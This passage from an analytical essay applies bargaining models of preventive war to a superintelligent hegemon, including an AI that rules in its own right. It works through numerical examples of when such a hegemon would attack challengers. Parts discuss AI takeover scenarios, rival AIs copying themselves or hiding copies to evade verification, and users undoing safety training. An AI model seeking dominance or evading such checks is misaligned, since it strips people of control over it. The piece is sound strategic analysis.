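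Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend sharing research on AI safety. They point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But of the two fears behind MAIM, shared safety research addresses only the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI. It may even strengthen the fear that a rival will use its AI against everyone else, because a leader that has learned to control its AI is better able to do so.

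### What would change the estimate

The clearest warning sign would be very fast AI progress in one country that its rivals could see but not match. Rendall and colleagues think preventive war would become especially likely if a rival's leading AIs were evidently improving themselves this quickly, and they suggest that the growing use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of such self-improvement. According to Delaney, a very sudden advance might be over before a rival could react, while a slow one might never open a large enough gap to fear. The risk of attack is therefore probably greatest if the advance takes between several months and a few years.

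The risk would also rise if the leader's models became much harder to steal. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in April 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States, and believed it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A rival that can copy the leader's work has less reason to destroy it. Better security would make the lead last longer and leave the rival less certain of what the leader was doing. Convincing evidence that AI could track submarines or stop most missiles would be even more alarming, because it would undermine Fearon's main reason for calm.

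So far, the US and Chinese governments do not behave as if they expect a decisive moment soon. President Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. A sudden turn to secrecy, or a large state project to build superintelligence first, would suggest that these expectations had changed.

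Reliable ways to check what a data centre is doing could lower the risk of an attack, because the two sides could then agree to slow down together and each could verify that the other was complying. But Delaney warns that openness without such an agreement can backfire, since a government that learned how far behind it was might become more willing to attack.

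## Which findings carry over to a superintelligent hegemon

Suppose one actor already dominates everyone else through superintelligence. Scholars disagree about whether anyone could reach that position, and nobody has observed an actor in it, so any claim about how it would treat challengers is an inference from much weaker hegemons. The inference is most reasonable where the conditions behind a finding would still hold. Most findings about states depend on four conditions: no authority stands above the states, war is costly, governments know little about their rivals' strength and plans, and dominant powers eventually decline.

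### Which conditions would still hold

A superintelligent hegemon would be an authority over everyone else, with none above it. It could make other states keep their agreements, inspect their laboratories and limit their computing power. A hegemon that could always enforce a limit on a challenger's power would not need to trust the challenger's promises. But nobody could enforce the hegemon's promises to the challenger, so the commitment problem would remain, with the challenger now having to trust the hegemon.

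The hegemon might lose very little by going to war. If it could disable a rival's computers in an afternoon with few deaths, it would avoid only small losses by negotiating instead. A rival whose nuclear weapons still worked would be an exception.

The hegemon would probably know more about its rivals than any government has, so it would be less likely to misjudge their strength and could deter secret projects by detecting them early. But its rivals' intentions would be harder to observe than their factories, and a dangerous AI project might be small enough to hide.

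Decline is the hardest condition to judge. Gilpin's hegemons declined because the international order became too expensive to maintain, their societies stopped reforming and their technology spread. Superintelligence might keep an economy growing fast enough to pay for the order, but it would not necessarily stop knowledge from spreading. As an invented example, suppose building a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips today and that number halves every two years. After 20 years, about 100 chips would be enough. The hegemon could then be further ahead than ever and still face more people able to build something it feared.

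The historical rates of war carry over badly, because they come from states to which all four conditions applied. The record of accommodation may not carry over well either. Britain gave way to the United States partly because it needed friends against Germany, and a hegemon without a serious rival has no such need. The finding that attacks on weapons programmes mostly just delay them depends on the target's ability to rebuild in secret, which a superintelligent hegemon might prevent. The bargaining models are easier to adapt, because their conditions are explicit and anyone can change the numbers.

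### When a near-certain winner would still attack

In Powell's model, a patient hegemon attacks a rising challenger if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in the challenger's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the benefits that war destroys. This condition does not depend on the challenger's starting strength, so it also applies to a hegemon that would almost certainly win. The table shows the share of the benefits such a hegemon could expect.

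| Challenger's chance of winning | War destroys | Hegemon's share if it fights now | Most it can keep in peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% | Hegemon attacks |
| Rises from 0.01 to 0.02 | 5% | 94.1% | 98.1% | Hegemon tolerates the rise |
| Rises from 0.01 to 0.10 | 5% | 94.1% | 90.5% | Hegemon attacks |
| Stays at 0.01 | 0.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% | Hegemon has no reason to attack |

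The hegemon is in little danger in any of these cases. It attacks in the top row because a challenger with a 2 per cent chance of winning could demand about 2 per cent of the benefits instead of 1, while an attack would destroy only half a per cent. A very strong hegemon could therefore go to war over a tiny threat if the war destroyed less than the hegemon would otherwise have to concede.

The gain from attacking is also tiny, at about half a per cent of the benefits. The model includes only losses that matter to the hegemon. A hegemon that cared only about its own position would therefore count almost no losses from attacking, but if it cared even slightly about the people it would kill, their deaths would add to *d*, and that could be enough to stop it.

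The bottom row covers a rival that grows richer without becoming more likely to win. Even if it became ten times as rich, the hegemon would have no reason for preventive war. The hegemon would have grounds to restrict only the kinds of growth that could help someone overthrow it. In practice, these would be hard to separate from other kinds of growth, because computers that design medicines might also design weapons.

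Attacks that destroy little would be more dangerous if the hegemon had poor information. Suppose it does not know whether a challenger is secretly working to raise its chance from 0.01 to 0.02. If war destroys 0.5 per cent of the benefits, the hegemon prefers to attack once it thinks such secret work is about 50 per cent likely. If war destroys only 0.1 per cent, it prefers to attack at about 10 per cent, and nine out of ten attacks at that threshold would hit a challenger that was doing no such work. Close inspection could prevent most of these mistakes.

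A hegemon that ruled the whole world would also have many potential challengers. If 20 rivals all tried to overthrow it, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 18 per cent. At 2 per cent each, it would be about 33 per cent. Risks that look negligible individually could therefore worry a hegemon that expected to rule for a long time.

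Guarding against a rival might take many resources even if the rival never grew stronger. By Powell's reasoning about the resources that deterrence uses, a hegemon that devoted 1 per cent of its resources every year to guarding against a rival might prefer a war that destroyed 0.5 per cent. The argument holds only if victory ends the need for guarding. That is unlikely while other rivals remain, and a hegemon that still had to watch them would save few resources by removing one.

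### Whether a secure ruler is more tolerant

Research on governments suggests that rulers may do the most harm when they are powerful but afraid of losing power. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models elites who may block new technology because it makes them easier to replace. In the model, elites are unlikely to block it if they face strong political competition or are highly entrenched. They block it when competition is limited but their power is under threat, and more often when they have more to lose.

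Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* explains a similar choice with a two-period model. Suppose a ruler has an income of 1 in each period and a 99 per cent chance of staying in power for the second, so it can expect a total of 1.99. An investment would cost 10 per cent of the first period's income and raise the second period's income by half. If investing reduces the ruler's chance of staying in power to 98 per cent, it can expect 2.37, so it invests. If the chance falls to 70 per cent, it can expect only 1.95, so it does not invest, although the investment would have made the country as a whole richer.

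By analogy, a superintelligent hegemon might share useful technology freely while its lead was safe and withhold it once a rival came close to catching up. But the two-period model exaggerates how much risk such a hegemon would accept, because one that expected to rule for centuries would have far more to lose than one period's income.

Some field evidence suggests that insecure rulers behave worse. Henn (2021) reports on armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo that taxed, administered and protected villages. After a military operation permanently ended their ability to tax, the groups turned to violent robbery in the same villages. They had refrained from plunder while they could expect to keep taxing. The comparison is loose, because these groups had already lost control of the villages, whereas a threatened hegemon would still hold power and be trying to keep it.

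Since 1990, the United States has fought weak states despite its lead over other great powers, partly to keep them from obtaining a deterrent. This is evidence against the idea that security alone makes a hegemon peaceful. A superintelligent hegemon would have less need for such wars only if its lead also protected it against small groups with powerful weapons.

### A government facing an armed faction

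With such unequal power, the hegemon might be more like a government facing an armed faction than a state facing another state. Governments usually let their citizens become rich but try to stop them from raising private armies. Like a singleton, a successful government has no rival that can use force against it.

*Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (Powell 2013) models a government that decides in each period how much to offer an armed opposition and how fast to weaken it. The opposition can accept the offer and let itself be weakened, or fight to disrupt the process. In equilibrium, the government always tries to monopolise violence if it has coercive power, roughly the ability to make fighting less rewarding for the opposition. A superintelligent hegemon would have this power almost by definition. If the analogy holds, it would try to disarm every challenger, including weak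 ones.

In the model, the government can also do this peacefully. Its choice depends on what Powell calls contingent spoils, the extra benefits that come once a monopoly of violence makes people secure enough to do more business. If these are small, the government buys the opposition off and eliminates it as fast as it peacefully can, but if they are large, it tries to win by force.

A likely reason is that slow disarmament delays the extra benefits. Suppose peaceful disarmament would take ten years, while a war would take one year and destroy 20 per cent of a year's output. Leaving aside what the government pays the faction, if the extra benefits are worth 1 per cent of output a year, the nine-year delay loses 9 per cent, which is less than the war would destroy, so peace is better. If they are worth 5 per cent, the delay loses 45 per cent, and war looks better. These numbers are illustrative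 and do not come from the model.

A superintelligent hegemon could easily satisfy its rivals with concessions. A challenger with a 1 per cent chance of winning a war can expect less than 1 per cent of the benefits from fighting, so a small concession would satisfy it. The hegemon would be more tempted to use force if it believed that rivals were delaying something very valuable, such as the release of a technology that would be safe only if nobody else could misuse it. A hegemon with good intentions could have this motive too, and the motive might be stronger the more good it expected to do.

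A payoff would also leave the weaker side exposed. In the model, the opposition can prefer each offer to fighting and still end up unable to resist, so its consent would not show that it expected good treatment afterwards. Paine, who studies how rulers share power, notes that civil wars commonly end with rebel troops joining the national army without fully disarming. The rebels can then protect themselves if the government breaks its word, but they also remain a danger to it. A superintelligent hegemon could offer rivals a similar share in its armed forces or computing systems, at a similar risk to itself.

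Real governments do not always want the monopoly that the model predicts. *The Monopoly of Violence* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos, 2013) found that Colombian paramilitaries tended to persist where they delivered votes to presidential candidates with similar preferences. The effect was larger where the candidate would otherwise have done worse. *The Need for Enemies* (Fergusson, Robinson and colleagues) found that after its largest victories over the FARC rebels, the Colombian government reduced its efforts against them, especially in politically important municipalities. The paper argues that politicians with a reputation for fighting rebels need some rebels left to fight. Similar motives might lead a superintelligent hegemon to tolerate a challenger, but probably only if its rulers still had to compete for support.

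Civil wars are also a poor guide to how much resistance a stronger ruler would meet, though they can suggest what it would want to do. Governments with armed oppositions are often weak, and Powell reports that a quarter of civil wars last at least a decade. He also cites a study by Fearon and David Laitin of 30 randomly chosen civil wars, in which changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of the fighting. A faction under a world hegemon would have no foreign supporters.

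Powell argues that the commitment problem appears in domestic as well as international politics, wherever nobody can enforce a future division of power or wealth. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo, 2023) studies why power-sharing agreements are fragile and carry a risk of conflict, using a model in which a ruler sometimes gets a chance to grab more power and an opposition sometimes gets a chance to fight. Under a superintelligent hegemon, the opposition might never get another chance to fight, while the ruler could still grab more power.

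### Why promises might not reassure weaker states

In John Ikenberry's account, the United States reassured its allies by joining institutions that limited its freedom, but a hegemon that no longer needed allies could ignore such limits. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines what else the United States could do to reassure rivals who expected it to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. The aim is to keep those rivals from starting a preventive war, so the United States would have to make its promises before it became dominant and keep them afterwards.

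The power shift problem is that a country's present behaviour may reveal little about what it will do with far more power, and penalties that restrain it now may no longer matter once it has that power. The type shift problem is that its intentions may change too, because new leaders take over or the old ones find power tempting.

Public promises work when leaders have something to lose by breaking them, such as votes at home or partners abroad. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States benefited, and foreign governments could do little to punish a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest expect concern for reputation to remain some deterrent, since a country may prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough on its own to make the country keep its promises.

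A country cannot prove its good intentions by giving up money or weapons that it can't get back. Suppose a war would do 30 units of damage to the leading country, and an aggressive government there would gain 100 units from crushing its rivals. A restrained government would give up as much as 30 units to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 130, because peace now would also give it the chance to crush its rivals later. The aggressive government would therefore make any sacrifice that the restrained one would, so rivals can't tell from the sacrifice which kind of government they face.

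Changing intentions make reassurance harder still. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that believes the leading country's present government is restrained still attacks if the chance that the government will turn aggressive is above *c*/*V*, where *c* is what the rival would lose by fighting a preventive war and *V* is what it would lose if the leading country crushed it. If *c* is 30 and *V* is 90, the rival accepts a risk of up to one in three. If it could stop the leader by sabotage and lose only 9, it would accept no more than one in ten.

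Once the hegemon already dominates, a hopeless war would harm the weaker side about as much as the worst the hegemon might do. In this condition, *c* would then be close to *V*, and the weaker side would stay quiet whatever it expected. This goes beyond Patell and Guest's analysis, but it suggests that peace under a superintelligent hegemon would be poor evidence that anyone trusted it. Frightened states might also keep working on a deterrent in secret, as North Korea did, so the hegemon would still have some reason to reassure them.

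### Deposits and built-in limits

A deposit avoids the main problem with costs that a country cannot recover. The United States could place money or other assets in escrow with an independent third party, which would return them only if the country kept its word. A restrained government would expect to get everything back, while an aggressive one would lose the deposit if it attacked. In the earlier example, a deposit worth more than 100 would remove the aggressive government's reason to attack.

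Patell and Guest point out that if the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then. They suggest depositing computer chips in a country that could seize or destroy them, while the United States continued to use them remotely. The deposit could then last indefinitely.

It is also hard to decide how large a deposit should be, because AI might make the country much richer. If the country deposited a full year's output and its economy then grew by 30 per cent a year for two decades, the deposit would end up worth only about half a per cent of a year's output, unless the country kept adding to it.

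A country that has placed assets in escrow might also take them back by force. The holder could destroy the assets as soon as the country attacked anyone, so the country would have to strike the holder and its intended victim at the same time. But if a superintelligent hegemon had a 95 per cent chance of success against each, independently, it would still succeed against both about 90 per cent of the time. Escrow might therefore restrain a country that is still rising to dominance better than one that is already dominant.

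Built-in limits would make an attack difficult to carry out. One version is an AI system that refuses to help crush another country even if its own government orders it to. Another is what Eric Drexler called an active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. In a third version, a confirmed first strike would automatically lock or destroy some of the attacker's important assets, such as its military data centres. These limits could hold even if leaders changed their minds, as long as nobody could remove them.

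Present technology does not come close to making an AI reliably refuse to attack. Users can still get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo much of its safety training. Outsiders would have to check that the known systems obeyed the limits and that no secret systems existed. An AI that refused to attack could still produce scientific discoveries that people then turned into weapons. Active shields would have to make up most of the arsenal, and both sides would have reason to trick the sensors used to detect attacks. A simpler rule, such as disabling any missile that enters a certain area, would be easier to check.

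The limits would reassure rivals only if they also survived the development of new AI. Patell and Guest consider an AI that helps to build a successor only if the successor has the same limits. They warn that such a mechanism could make mistakes hard to correct, and that someone could use it to lock in bad principles as easily as respect for other countries.

They consider the speculative mechanisms to be far outside normal national security policy and do not claim that restraint is the best option. They also think it would be very hard to reassure rivals who were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to crush them. Reassurance is more promising if rivals doubt either of these things or expect to catch up eventually. Rivals would have fewer of these doubts once one power dominated, so the hegemon would have to accept any serious limits early.

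### People who rule through AI, and an AI that rules

If people controlled the superintelligence, much of what scholars have learned about governments would still apply. Leaders would grow old, compete with colleagues and care about their standing. Their intentions could change after an election or coup, so the type shift problem would be severe.

Rivalry inside the hegemon could also cause wars that the hegemon as a whole should avoid. Powell models a governing faction that is more likely to keep power if it wins a war. Suppose the hegemon would win with probability 0.99, war would destroy 5 per cent of the benefits, and the faction in power receives 80 per cent of what the country has while the other receives 20 per cent. The governing faction has a 60 per cent chance of staying in power in peacetime and an 80 per cent chance after a victory. The country keeps about 99 per cent of the benefits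 in peace but can expect only 94 per cent from war. The faction's expected share, however, rises from about 55 per cent in peace to 64 per cent in war, so it prefers to fight even though the challenger is not growing.

Domestic institutions could restrain such leaders. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action, but existing proposals might not cover attacks by AI. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were likely to last more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours. The leaders would also need fewer people to carry out their orders, so officials and soldiers would have fewer chances to refuse.

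An AI that ruled in its own right might not face elections, old age or rival factions. It could be extremely patient, and in Powell's model patience makes preventive war more attractive if the gains are permanent. Its goals might also be more stable than a government's. That would reassure challengers only if they knew what the goals were, and if the goals were bad, they could not hope for an election or a new leader to change them. Copies or successors of the AI might also develop different aims, so we can't assume it would stay unified.

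### States and rival AIs as challengers

A challenger state has people, territory and perhaps nuclear weapons. War against it could kill millions, which makes *d* large for a hegemon that cares about those people or could suffer retaliation. The state would also need visible resources, such as power stations and chip factories, to become more dangerous. A hegemon could monitor these and leave most of the state's economy alone.

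A rival AI might grow much faster than a rising state, by copying itself onto more computers or finding a way to use them better, so the hegemon might have to act before it was sure of the threat. The hegemon might also lose very little by destroying or isolating the AI, especially if it gave no weight to the AI's interests. Under Powell's inequality, a large jump in power and a small loss from attacking are the worst combination for peace. If the hegemon were itself an AI, it might not need human approval to act.

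Rival AIs might be able to agree on limits that no government could credibly accept, if each could examine how the other worked and confirm that nobody had altered it since. That would ease the commitment problem. But people cannot yet verify such things about much simpler systems, and an AI might hide part of itself or leave a copy elsewhere. Until such checks are reliable, a hegemon could reasonably be stricter with rival AIs than with states.

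### The case that nothing carries over

A sceptic could reject all these comparisons because every hegemon on record was a human organisation with limited knowledge and a limited lead. A superintelligence might persuade its challengers to want something else, or find solutions that no person has thought of, so a "chance of winning" might have no clear meaning. It might also want things that have little to do with wealth, security or status.

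Another reason for doubt is that the model's result depends on quantities that nobody can estimate precisely enough. For a challenger whose chance rises from 0.01 to 0.02, attack is better than tolerance in the model only if war destroys less than about 1 per cent of the benefits. Powell himself says that such models are too general to calibrate seriously. The shifts in power that they require may also seem implausibly large, since a weakening state can usually offset some of its losses by spending more on arms. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) describes economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive war as exceedingly rare.

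Even the best statistical evidence for the mechanism comes from a very different setting, American state politics. According to Powell, a party there that expects to lose its majority is more likely to adopt rules that make its policies harder to change, and studies by Rui de Figueiredo and Richard Vanden Bergh support this. But the pattern depends on strong institutions in which a few seats can transfer control of a legislature, and Powell doubts that it is very informative about places without them.

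These objections are good reasons not to apply a historical rate of war to a superintelligence. They are weaker against reasoning about incentives, which does not require the actor to be human. Any actor that values its position, would suffer losses from suppressing a challenger, and expects that challenger to become more dangerous faces the same trade-off as a state. If a superintelligence could persuade every rival to give up, it could suppress them with almost no losses, which corresponds to a *d* close to zero in the model. A breakthrough in AI might also resemble the loss of a legislative majority, since a small further advance could suddenly transfer a great deal of power. Such sudden shifts were rare when states grew by building factories, but they might become common.

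The reply works less well against the sceptic's point about goals. An actor that valued dominance for its own sake might suppress harmless rivals whatever it lost by doing so, and one that valued other people's independence might accept real danger to protect it. We cannot tell from Powell's inequality which kind of actor a superintelligence would be. If people directed it, their history would offer some guidance, but if it ruled by itself, predicting its goals would require its designers to know what they had built.
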